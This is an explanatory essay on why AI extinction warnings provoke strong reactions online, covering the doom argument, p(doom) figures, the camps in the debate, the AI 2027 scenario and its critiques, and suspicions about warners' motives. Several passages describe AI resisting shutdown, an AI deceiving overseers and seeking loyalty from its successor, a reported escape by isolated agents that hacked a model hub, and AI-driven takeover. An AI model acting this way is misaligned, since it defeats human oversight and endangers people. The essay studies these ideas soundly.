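# Why AI doom narratives provoke strong reactions online, and what engaging with them costs a reputation

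## What the doom claims are, and who argues about them

AI doom narratives are stories, forecasts and arguments in which artificial intelligence kills humanity or permanently takes away its control over its future. They range from philosophy books to month-by-month scenarios to a single percentage in a social-media post. An extinction warning is a public statement that AI might cause human extinction, with or without a story attached. Until about 2023, both circulated mainly among philosophers, a few AI researchers and members of some online forums. Company heads, senators and newspaper columnists now argue about them too, more heatedly than people usually argue about forecasts.

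### The core claim

Most doom narratives concern superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly every intellectual task. How close any existing system comes to that is itself in dispute. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, lay out the usual reasoning from the academic literature. Slightly condensed, it has four steps:

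1. **AI may come to exceed human ability.** The mathematician I. J. Good described one route in 1965: a system good enough at AI research improves itself, and each improvement makes the next one easier.
2. **Its goals may differ from ours.** People find it hard to specify exactly what they want. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and then found that he could not eat.
3. **It may resist correction.** Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running, keeps its goal and acquires resources. A system with the wrong goal would therefore have a reason to prevent its own shutdown. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence.
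4. **The result may be irreversible.** A system far better than people at planning and persuasion could anticipate their attempts to regain control.

The AI in these claims does not act out of malice. The stock example, which the journalist Jesse Singal retells for newcomers in *Will AI Kill You?*, is a machine that turns the whole universe, including people, into paperclips.

Critics reject different steps in the doom argument. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects first to the idea of superintelligence. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), which restates doubts he first published in 2018, he argues that an intelligent system is a mechanism good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that each generation of GPT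 models has been more capable than the last, and that nobody has a good argument for placing the limit on AI capability just below human level. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objects to the step about goals because she does not believe that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values. Prakash Narayanan, an investor turned commentator interviewed by Liron Shapira in *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, accepts very rapid progress but denies that any one system could take over, because he expects many AIs to compete in a market where somebody has to pay for every data centre.

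In some doom narratives, the catastrophe comes from accident or misuse rather than from a rebellious machine. Swoboda and colleagues treat this as a separate route, in which AI helps a small group of people make a biological weapon. The distinction matters when someone quotes a probability of doom, because it is often unclear whether the figure includes such deaths.

### From mailing lists to the Senate

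In the 1990s and early 2000s, technology enthusiasts discussed superintelligence on mailing lists, notably Extropians and SL4. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, began there as an optimist but changed his mind. In 2009 he founded LessWrong, a forum devoted to better reasoning, whose members, known as rationalists, discussed arguments about AI risk early on. Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, then made the philosophical case at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014).

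The subject reached the general press in 2023. In March OpenAI released GPT-4, and the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of more powerful models for at least six months. In May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize, announced he was leaving Google so he could criticise the industry freely. The same month the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, whose signatories included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. It called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2024).

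In 2025, two works widened the readership again. AI 2027, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a scenario forecast, which presents a prediction as a dated sequence of events. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, was a bestseller.

In September 2026, the resignation post of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, spread across X. People already had a recent incident in mind, because in July a swarm of AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had hacked Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, pointed out that others had said much the same before Coxon. But Coxon also had the less usual public support of a senior colleague, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Hubinger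 put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. In Washington, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence and called his colleagues to a briefing.

### p(doom), and what people mean by "doomer"

Hubinger's 10% is an example of a p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI causes such a catastrophe. Rationalists used the notation as shorthand (the earliest known use seems to be a LessWrong comment from 2009), and journalists picked it up after GPT-4. The figures are hard to compare because people attach them to different events and periods, and only some assume that superintelligence gets built. The table lists figures that Axios, Pinker and Shapira report, and two more from Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked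 at several AI laboratories.

| Who | Stated figure | Probability of what |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | over 10% | human extinction within the next decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction |
| Scott Alexander | 20–33% | AI extinguishes humanity, no date given |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" |
| Paul Christiano, 2023 | about 50% | humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI |
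| Geoffrey Irving, 2026 | 50% | doom, if someone creates superintelligence |
| Prakash Narayanan, 2026 | "literally zero" | doom by 2050 |

Christiano's estimate depends heavily on how doom is defined. In the same 2023 post, he put the chance of extinction at only about 20%, less than half his other estimate. Narayanan's zero is even stranger, because he also sees a 5% chance that silicon substitutes will have replaced every human body by 2050, which many people would call doom.

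Outsiders often interpret these numbers differently from the people who state them. Axios explains that 10% can express enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology inside an AI lab, whereas a passenger who heard 10% from an aircraft maker's head of safety would get off the plane. Accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster, instead reply that the number is made up and dismiss the worry along with it, according to Isaac King's LessWrong post *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024).

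The word "doomer" is looser than p(doom). People apply it to at least three views.

- **Extinction is plausible enough to act on.** This is the view in the 2023 statement, and Hinton and many AI researchers hold it. By this standard Altman was a doomer on the day he signed.
- **Extinction is probable.** Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, has given 70–80%.
- **Extinction is all but certain.** Yudkowsky and Soares both put the odds above 95%. The title of their book is a conditional, though, and they campaign to stop anyone from meeting the condition.

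In arguments about climate change, "doomer" usually means someone who thinks that extinction is coming and that trying to prevent it is pointless. Hardly anyone in the AI debate thinks this, but people who have the climate meaning in mind mistake AI "doomers" for fatalists.

Because these views share a label, a person who holds one has to answer for another. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) describes both AI 2027 and the Yudkowsky and Soares book as claiming that superintelligent AI will "almost certainly" destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. That is close to Yudkowsky's position on what happens once someone builds such a system, but it poorly describes the view of Alexander, who helped write AI 2027 and puts the chance of extinction at one in three at most. He and Kokotajlo are both credited on the scenario, but they belong under different headings in the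 list above.

The label "doomer" also covers people who disagree about policy. In November 2026 a hostile opinion piece, *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, applied it both to Anthropic and to the signatories of a public statement attacking Anthropic, including Soares. Anthropic wants to build superintelligence carefully, while the signatories want nobody to build it. The writer justified the shared label by arguing that both want to take power away from ordinary people, a description neither would accept.

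Few of the people given the name chose it, and many consider it an insult. Replacements have not caught on. "AI pessimist" also fits Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two scholars who are equally scathing about AI and about talk of extinction. In the LessWrong discussion of *What's in a name?*, commenters suggested "AI risk skeptic" for the other side and some unwieldy coinages, and one complained that the exercise was juggling with definitions. Elsewhere on the site, an exasperated commenter said that the available terms were either inaccurate or rude, and that he would use a rude one.

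### The parties

Rationalists supplied much of the early argument, and effective altruists supplied much of the money. According to TechTarget, effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose how to do the most good, took shape in Oxford and the San Francisco Bay Area in the late 2000s and began with causes such as global poverty before turning towards AI. The two groups overlap with each other and with AI-safety researchers, who look for ways to make AI systems do what their operators intend. Despite the overlap, one group's beliefs are not a reliable guide to another's. Even among safety researchers, some think a hostile takeover is highly probable, while others only decline to rule it out.

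AI-ethics critics put present harms first, such as biased systems, surveillance and exploited labour. They often dislike AI companies at least as much as doomers do. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a 2023 *Nature* editorial, made their standard complaint that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages investment, weakens the case for regulation and lets a small group of executives dominate the discussion. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026) gave the same reply from the left to the September 2026 surge, directing readers to the damage in medicine, education and war.

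Accelerationists think the real danger is delay. They expect AI to do immense good and fear that panic and regulation will prevent it. The most prominent accelerationist is the investor Marc Andreessen, and the movement's slogan is "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, a play on effective altruism. Narayanan had "e/acc" in his X profile for a time, then decided that the movement was not for him.

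*The Singularity Paradox*, a newsletter essay on Coxon's resignation, divides the staff of AI companies into people who work there because they believe AI will kill everyone without them, and people who build superhuman AI because there is nothing they would rather do. Their bosses also disagree in public. Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) contrasts Amodei's warning that AI could wipe out humanity with the view of Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that this is nonsense.

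Sceptics of rapid progress doubt the timetable more than the importance of the technology. The best-known are the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan (no connection with Prakash) and Sayash Kapoor, who published "AI as Normal Technology" in April 2025, the same month as AI 2027. Thompson (2026) writes in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that they group AI with electricity, the car and the internet, which all changed the world but left people time to adapt. The two camps get on well enough to have written a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), in which the AI 2027 side repeated that it expects a radical transformation within about ten years, possibly including superintelligence.

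With this many parties, whether someone is "for or against AI" predicts very little. A LessWrong post, *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public*, groups them into doomers, realists and boosters, and observes that on almost every important issue two of these groups agree with each other and disagree with the third. Doomers and realists agree that AI poses serious risks and that boosters play them down. Doomers and boosters agree that AI will be enormously powerful, which realists tend to doubt. A newcomer who hears only one of these debates will probably misjudge who agrees with whom in the next.

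### Where they meet

People on LessWrong and the EA Forum, its effective-altruist counterpart, tend to write long posts with explicit probabilities and replies of several paragraphs. Readers there already know the core claim, so writers skip it. On X the same people write for a general audience but have no room to explain the background. Coxon posted his resignation on X, and Alexander challenged Pinker there to a debate with money at stake.

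Substack, a newsletter service, hosts long written arguments between the camps. Alexander, Singal, Shapira, and Narayanan and Kapoor all publish there. Hacker News, a link-sharing site run by the start-up investor Y Combinator, has a readership of programmers. Reddit is divided into thousands of separately moderated forums, so how an extinction warning is received depends on the forum. Bluesky, a rival to X (formerly Twitter), attracted many academics and journalists who left X after Elon Musk bought it.

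### Disbelief, distaste and disqualification

People on all these sites respond to extinction warnings in ways that are easy to run together and need different answers.

Disbelief is the judgement that the claim is false or badly supported. Pinker's argument about intelligence is an example, and so is Prakash Narayanan's estimate of zero. Evidence can, in principle, strengthen or weaken this judgement. In his reply to Pinker, Alexander cites Pinker's 2023 observation that chatbots could not work out that someone alive in the morning and in the evening was alive in the afternoon, and his doubt that they would improve exponentially. Later models could solve much harder problems, which counts against Pinker's forecasts about capability but does not settle whether a more capable system would want to harm anyone.

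Distaste is an aversion to someone making a claim, or to how they make it, and it doesn't require disbelief. King complains that p(doom) is terrible rhetoric for people who are worried about extinction. LessWrong readers have objected that reading bleak posts on their own site made nobody happier or more productive, without suggesting that the posts were wrong. More evidence won't reduce this distaste, though a change of tone might.

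Disqualifying a speaker means deciding that nothing they say on the subject deserves a hearing, because of who they are, whom they know or what they stand to gain. Singal calls one version "the weirdo argument", which holds that rationalists' fears can be ignored because they live in unusual ways. His example is a *New York Times* column in which the computer scientist Cal Newport argued that apocalyptic talk from AI leaders reflects how rationalists always speak, and is no sign that the leaders have seen evidence the rest of us have not. Newport's point is a good reason to give their testimony less weight, since a person's alarm is weaker evidence if his friends have been alarmed for twenty years, but it does not weaken an argument that anyone can check.

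Reactions to the argument and to the person making it often come together. When Pinker declined the debate, he said he had offered reasonable arguments, while Alexander accused him of personal attacks. Alexander then answered the arguments in the first part of his letter and, as he cheerfully announced, impugned Pinker's honour in the second. People separated the two less clearly when they responded to Hubinger's post. Axios reports that they widely took it for either a communications disaster or fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock-market flotation, and neither reading depends on whether the 10% figure is right.

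## The objection that doom scenarios are fiction or religion

Many people disqualify an extinction warning because of what it resembles. They have seen the film, or met the man with the sandwich board, and they see no reason to work through an argument about instrumental goals. Critics usually make this objection in a sentence or a joke. Swoboda and colleagues, who complain that scepticism about AI extinction has had little rigorous academic treatment, reconstruct three popular sceptical arguments, and this isn't one of them. Set out in their manner, it would run roughly like this:

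1. The claim that AI will kill everyone has the form of science fiction or apocalyptic prophecy.
2. Claims of that form have usually been false.
3. So people may dismiss it without examining it.

### Form, track record and dismissal

Every extinction warning shares its subject with science fiction. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", manufactured workers kill every human being except one. But only some of the warnings are told as stories. The core claim is an argument in four steps, and the 2023 extinction statement is a single sentence with no characters.

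Apocalyptic predictions have a bad record. William Miller, a Baptist preacher, persuaded tens of thousands of Americans that Christ would return by March 1844. When that prediction failed, his followers settled on 22 October, which failed too. Warnings that sounded scientific have also come to nothing. In 1910 newspapers reported that cyanogen, a poisonous gas that astronomers had found in the tail of Halley's Comet, might end life on Earth when the planet passed through the tail, and hucksters sold comet pills. The tail was far too thin to hurt anyone. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler warned about self-copying nanomachines that could consume the living world, a prospect soon nicknamed "grey goo". Nobody has built one, and Drexler later argued that nanotechnology didn't need machines capable of copying themselves uncontrollably.

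Other dangers that sounded ridiculous turned out to be real. H. G. Wells put "atomic bombs" in a novel in 1914. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932, and a year later, irritated by a report that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic power as "moonshine", he worked out how a nuclear chain reaction could work. Wells got many details wrong, such as having his bombs explode for weeks, but he was right that a single bomb could destroy a city. In the eighteenth century, many educated Europeans dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky as peasant superstition. In 1980, Luis and Walter Alvarez and two colleagues published evidence that a rock from space about ten kilometres across had wiped out the dinosaurs.

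So the base rate depends on which claims are grouped with AI. It is close to zero for doomsday cults and a good deal higher for dangers that physicists took seriously. Predictions of human extinction have always failed, because nobody would be left to record a success. That explanation doesn't apply to predictions of smaller catastrophes, since people would survive to record them.

When the stakes are this high, even a very low base rate would not justify dismissing a doom scenario without examining it. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues did the calculation and learned that he was wrong. Testing a bomb without doing the calculation, because the idea sounded absurd, would have been reckless.

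A more defensible version of the objection is that nobody has time to examine every prophecy, so dismissing those that sound like a bad film is a quick first filter. A sensible filter still needs to allow exceptions, and a forecaster's track record can justify one. In *On AI 2027* (2025), a blogger explains that they would normally have laughed at such a forecast and ignored it, but read AI 2027 because its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had made similar predictions in 2021 that looked prescient, if a little off in timing and detail.

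### What AI 2027 narrates

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that focuses on building AI to speed up AI research. Each of its models, from Agent-1 onwards, helps build the next. China steals Agent-2 in February 2027. Within weeks OpenBrain has an AI that outperforms its best programmers, and by autumn it has Agent-4, which does AI research better than any human. Staff then find evidence that Agent-4 is working against them and trying to make its successor loyal to itself.

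From this point the story has two endings. In the "race" ending, a committee of officials and executives lets the work continue because it fears China. Agent-5 wins people's trust, and in 2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, and OpenBrain rebuilds its models so that people can follow their reasoning. Humanity survives, with a very small group of people in charge.

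Kokotajlo became known outside OpenAI for refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left the company. His co-authors include Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more entertaining, and the forecaster Eli Lifland. In *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, counted almost a million visitors to the website in the first few weeks and 166,000 views of one podcast interview. Team members gave talks at Harvard and at OpenAI. Vice-President JD Vance told an interviewer that he had read the scenario.

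AI 2027 defends its scenario by comparing it to a war game. No military planner expects a simulated invasion of Taiwan to match a real one, but planners run the simulations so that less will surprise them. The authors also worked differently from most novelists. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it all and started again. They say they weren't aiming at any particular ending in the race version. They did aim at a good outcome in the slowdown version, and found it harder to write.

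### The funding pitch and the thriller

The blogger SE Gyges argued that AI 2027 amounts to OpenAI's investor pitch. Gyges wrote in August 2025 that OpenAI had lost about $5 billion in the previous year, was trying to raise $40 billion, and would not survive another five years unless it raised more money or changed course. In AI 2027, a company with a very similar name, OpenBrain, makes the breakthrough just in time. By October 2027 it is worth $8 trillion and its rivals barely matter.

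Gyges argues that Kokotajlo still sees the world as OpenAI does, not that he is deliberately shilling for a company he left in protest. AI 2027 states in a footnote that its writers hope the events will not happen, and the story has an obvious drawback as a pitch to investors, since everyone dies in one of its two endings. The AI Futures Project had already defended OpenBrain's dominance in a reply to another critic, saying that most industries have a technological leader and that when progress is very fast, even a small lead in time becomes a large gap in capability. One co-author disagreed with most of Gyges's points but commended him for reading the whole scenario carefully, which apparently few critics had done.

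Gyges made a stronger point about how people would read the story. Much of the plot is an arms race, so a reader can finish it believing that the main danger is losing to China. When the interviewer asked Vance whether the United States could pause if AI were getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Gyges took this as a complete failure to make officials consider a pause, while a LessWrong commenter considered it a big accomplishment that a vice-president had not ruled one out. Vance might well have given the same answer without reading AI 2027, so the exchange is weak evidence for either view.

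The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, made fun of the scenario's fancy graphs and big-name authors. He called it "undeniably vivid" and said its flourishes reminded him of a thriller, quoting a passage about a troubled president who worries that the AIs may be sucking up to him before they betray him. A newsletter, *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast*, also credits Marcus with the objection that the scenario lacks the probabilistic framework a serious forecast needs. That objection is fair for the story, which follows one path at a time, but less fair for the research supplements, which include simulations of a great many possible futures, although those simulations had problems too.

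### titotal's critique of the timeline model

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal criticized in detail the supplement that estimates when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder", defined as an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. He had been content to wait for the predictions to fail, but the story kept spreading.

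The simpler of the supplement's two models starts from measurements by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems on tasks of known length. An AI's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled human needs. The model starts at 15 minutes in 2025 and assumes the horizon keeps doubling. In one version, each doubling takes the same time. In the "superexponential" version, which the authors weighted at 45% (titotal put it at about 40%), each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

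With titotal's figure of 4.5 months for the initial doubling, the next takes 4.05 months, then about 3.6, and so on. The times shrink quickly enough for an infinite number of them to have a finite sum:

$$4.5 + 4.5(0.9) + 4.5(0.9)^2 + \dots = \frac{4.5}{1-0.9} = 45 \text{ months}$$

After *n* doublings, $45(1-0.9^n)$ months have passed. The table gives the resulting horizons, counting a working year as 2,000 hours.

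| Doublings | Months elapsed | Length of task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 15 minutes |
| 2 | 8.6 | 1 hour |
| 5 | 18.4 | 8 hours |
| 10 | 29.3 | 256 hours |
| 20 | 39.5 | about 130 working years |
| 40 | 44.3 | about 137 million working years |

At 45 months the horizon is infinite. When titotal asked for its value in 2030, the formula returned a complex number.

The authors' *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, which followed in December, confirms the 10% figure and gives the same formula for the limit. The 4.5 months was only the middle of a range. According to titotal, the 80% interval ran from 2.5 to 9 months, which would put the limit anywhere between 25 and 90 months. The model also never gets as far as infinity, because it stops once the AI reaches the horizon that each forecaster requires of a superhuman coder. (It then adds some time for the AI to become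 cheap and fast enough, and takes some off because AI is speeding up the research.)

Stopping early does not remove the problem, though. Lifland required a horizon of ten years, and his colleague Nikola Jurkovic required six weeks. On the curve in the table, that large difference in how good an AI has to be moves the date by less than eight months.

The starting point matters even less, because it doesn't appear in the formula for the limit. Peter Johnson, another critic, set the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds, and the model's median date for a superhuman coder was still 2035. The forecasters replied that a lower starting horizon should come with a longer doubling time, because they think the ease of doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. That is a reasonable fix, but the forecast still depends on the doubling time and the 10%, and the forecasters admit that they hadn't spent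 much time choosing the curve. Changing the 10% to 8% moves the limit from 45 months to 56.

They do give two reasons to expect some curve of this kind. An AI that beats humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so if anyone ever builds one, growth must at some point be faster than exponential. They also expect long tasks to have more in common with one another than short ones do, since all long tasks depend on planning and noticing mistakes. These reasons suggest that the curve eventually bends upward, but they don't show that it was already bending at a horizon of 15 minutes. Lifland's own hunch is that the effect becomes substantial at horizons somewhere between weeks and months.

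Some of the other problems titotal found were plain mistakes. Run backwards, the model implied that AI help had slowed research in 2022. The authors traced this to a bug, and fixing it moved the median date nine months later. A graph they had circulated as a picture of the forecast did not come from the model. They paid titotal and Johnson $500 each. In the simpler model, with Lifland's parameters, all the corrections together moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029, which nearly doubled the time from publication. They also cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

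The authors still reject titotal's description of the model as "bad" and argue that modelling plus intuition beats intuition alone. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was grateful for the substance of the critique but also disliked the word "bad", and thought that titotal sometimes demanded too close a fit with past data. Yet the past data are of limited use for choosing between forecasts. titotal fitted two curves to METR's eleven data points, and both matched about equally well. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months. The authors liked that part enough to say it would have suited their own blog.

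How much this damages the story depends on how much the story relied on the timeline model, which many readers overestimated. The authors had chosen 2027 based on Kokotajlo's earlier median estimate and a cruder calculation, and they wrote the scenario and the supplements at the same time. By publication his median had moved to 2028, which they disclosed in a footnote. They estimate that the timeline model got about 5% of the effort that went into the scenario. People who call AI 2027 fiction have a point here, because the graphs made the plot look better supported than it was.

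### Why detail persuades

Gyges also complained that many separate things have to go the way the authors expect, and that each departure makes the later events less likely. This applies to any scenario, however good its graphs are. Suppose a story needs five steps, each with an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. Most people would call each step likely, but the chance of all five is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33%, so the story is about twice as likely to go wrong somewhere as to come true.

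Adding detail to a scenario can't make it more probable, but readers tend to find it more likely because each detail gives them a cause and makes the outcome easier to picture. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year, and another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the same break would follow. The second group gave higher estimates, although a break after an invasion can't be more probable than a break for any reason.

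The same arithmetic affects what a scenario leaves out. The AI Futures Project gives the example of three possible causes of delay, each with a 30% chance: a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest. None is likely enough to belong in the most probable story. But if they are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%, so some delay is more likely than not. This is one reason the authors' most likely single year was earlier than their median.

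None of this gives a probability for doom itself. A scenario with a 33% chance of happening can lead to an outcome with a 60% chance if other routes lead there too, so a sceptic who multiplies the probabilities of the steps in AI 2027 is arguing only against that scenario. Even that scenario could be right about very fast progress while its concrete details are wrong, as a commenter on *My AI predictions for 2027* observed. Believers, for their part, can't take much comfort from details that come true by luck.

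### The case for writing scenarios anyway

A vague warning that AI might escape control is hard to argue with because it gives no specifics. A story has to state who does what, so readers can ask why. The computer engineer Wei Dai asked why the supposedly brilliant Agent-4 lets its overseers lock down its shared memory without resisting. Kokotajlo called this a good objection and suggested that Agent-4 might be superb at research but poor at office politics. Readers would not have noticed that assumption about AI if they had been given only a percentage estimate of the risk.

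The technology writer Steve Newman found a larger one. The authors estimated that reaching full superintelligence would take about a hundred years without help from AI and about one year with it. Newman pointed out that if even one part of the research resists speeding up, it will hold back all the rest. The authors endorsed a reply by another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, that an AI better than the best humans at everything would leave no human task as the bottleneck. The two sides know what they disagree about, because Greenblatt conceded that a shortage of computing power could still be a bottleneck.

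Scenarios also contain claims that people can check. "AI 2027" predicted that only 4% of Americans would name AI in Gallup's "most important problem" poll in 2027. Its authors also took an even-odds $100 bet that the superhuman coder in their scenario would arrive by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, will lose $800 if the scenario proves as accurate by April 2028 as Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, and win $100 if it doesn't. The authors have since revised their dated predictions.

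They also invited people to write rival scenarios, since a scenario is easier to compare with another scenario than with a dismissal. titotal wrote "Slopworld", in which companies replace professionals with unreliable chatbots, but said it wasn't a forecast. His main objection was to people who promoted a shaky model on podcasts and to others who made life decisions because of it. In the argument that followed on LessWrong, one reader called gripping storytelling a symmetric weapon, meaning that it works just as well for a false claim as for a true one. That is correct, so it makes sense to look for the checkable parts of a scenario before being moved by the rest.

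### The religion comparison

People who call AI doom a religion usually mean the community as much as the claim. They see a prophecy, which AI 2027 dates, and a promise of salvation, because many of the same people expect a well-behaved superintelligence to abolish disease and perhaps death. They also see a chosen few who understood early, mostly on one website, and a tithe, because some effective altruists pledge a tenth of their income. Gyges goes further and describes OpenAI as a sect that broke away from this movement and chose money over the faith whenever the two conflicted. In that reading, Kokotajlo is a dissenter who left the church but kept most of its doctrine, though Gyges adds that none of this makes him wrong.

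Other features of doom scenarios fit the comparison with religion poorly. The core claim does not rely on revelation or sacred authority, and anyone can dispute its steps. Believers do not expect to be spared, which removes much of the usual appeal of belonging to a chosen few. They also do not treat the end as inevitable, since people who fear it campaign for treaties and regulation. Somebody has even been paid $500 for finding mistakes in the prediction, which churches rarely do with their prophecies.

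Willingness to revise a date distinguishes forecasters from prophets less than it seems to, since Miller's followers revised theirs too. They did so after the day had passed, and with no loss of confidence. Kokotajlo moved his median before 2027 arrived, and the later corrections lowered the stated probability. Readers can look for these differences in timing and confidence without settling any question about AI.

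The comparison to religion also applies to accelerationists, who promise a paradise brought about by the same technology and can sound just as devout. Someone who doubts that AI will change much can reject both groups as believers, but then has to defend that doubt. The comparison can help explain why people hold a belief, since a community that offers friends and a purpose will keep some members for reasons other than the evidence. This makes their testimony weaker evidence, as with the rationalists' long-standing alarm, but doesn't affect whether their arguments are sound.

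### The certainty in a title

Doom scenarios are easiest to compare to fiction or religion when the writer sounds certain, as in the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares limit the claim to superintelligence built with anything like present methods and understanding. They also include a fictional story about an AI named Sable that escapes its makers.

The *Guardian*'s reviewer took the book's argument seriously, while *New Scientist* ran a headline flatly denying that AI will kill us all. Some of the more telling objections came from people who already worry about AI. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, and Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, both complained that the case depends on a sudden jump in AI capability that the book does too little to establish. If progress is more gradual, people may get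 chances to notice and correct failures, and "everyone dies" becomes one of several possible outcomes. Alexander, who also reviewed the book, puts the odds of extinction far lower than its authors do. Because the title is so certain, even a reader who puts the risk at 20% has to disagree with it.

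## Suspicion about the motives of those who warn

People who don't dismiss an extinction warning as fiction often ask who profits from it. Critics tend to combine several suspicions. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) moves from Anthropic's wish for regulation to the donors behind campaign groups and a scholarship that Jacob Coxon took in 2022, then to the company's planned share sale. All of this may be worth knowing, but it supports different accusations, some of which conflict. An executive who exaggerates a danger to impress investors is being dishonest, but a campaigner can help that executive by accident while sincerely believing the warning.

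| Accusation | What would support it | What would weaken it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies exaggerate danger to advertise their power | Executives sound more alarmed in front of investors than in private | They tone the warnings down when they are selling |
| Incumbents want rules that shut out rivals | They back rules that hurt smaller firms most, and fight rules that would cost them more | They accept liability for harm, or limits that bind only themselves |
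| Campaigners and researchers live off alarm | Their alarm grows with their funding and ignores contrary evidence | They turn down better-paid work, or revise their forecasts when the evidence changes |
| Sincere warners help the companies | Founders and investors acted because of the warnings | The same people would have built the same systems anyway |

### Danger as advertising

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, argues that AI executives have a financial reason to exaggerate the danger of AI. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter in The Batch, he reasons that a technology that could destroy the world must be powerful, and that investors pay for power. He adds that a frightening technology lets executives present themselves as saviours by promising that their own version, unlike their competitors', will be safe.

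In 2023, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how technology companies communicate, described AI companies' warnings about their own technology as "AI Panic Marketing". Her main example in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* is Sam Altman, who repeatedly told interviewers that he was a little scared of what OpenAI was building. She compares this to the disinformation scare, when critics who claimed that Facebook's advertisements could persuade anyone of anything were in effect promoting the company to advertisers.

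This shows that fear could sell AI, but not that Altman exaggerated his fear to sell it. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) similarly defends Elon Musk on the grounds that he gave $10 million to AI-safety work two years before critics first called his warnings a tactic. That is weaker evidence, because Musk co-founded OpenAI in the same year as the donation and may already have had something to sell before anyone accused him.

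It is also unclear that a sales pitch for AI needs to mention extinction. A company can claim that its product will replace accountants without claiming that it might cause human extinction. Willison (2025) reposted a passage in which the writer Cory Doctorow says AI companies promise investors software that can do a worker's job, so that the employer can fire the worker and split the salary with the AI company. Doctorow is not trying to flatter the industry, and his account of its pitch does not mention extinction.

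### Rules that shut out rivals

Safety rules often cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. If compulsory audits cost $50 million a year, they would bankrupt a start-up with $20 million in the bank, but the same amount is about 0.15% of the $33.2 billion in revenue that Anthropic reported for the first nine months of 2026 (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). A large company can therefore gain from a rule that costs it money, which economists call raising rivals' costs. Regulatory capture is the broader problem of regulators serving the industry they are supposed to control.

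David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). He went further in September 2026, saying that the companies wanted to form a cartel. He was replying to Dario Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed that outside evaluators work permanently inside AI companies, that regulation cover every American company at the frontier, and that the government waive antitrust law for certain safety conversations between competitors. According to the newsletter The Dossier, Vice-President Vance suggested that the campaign might be a "Trojan horse" to protect the largest companies.

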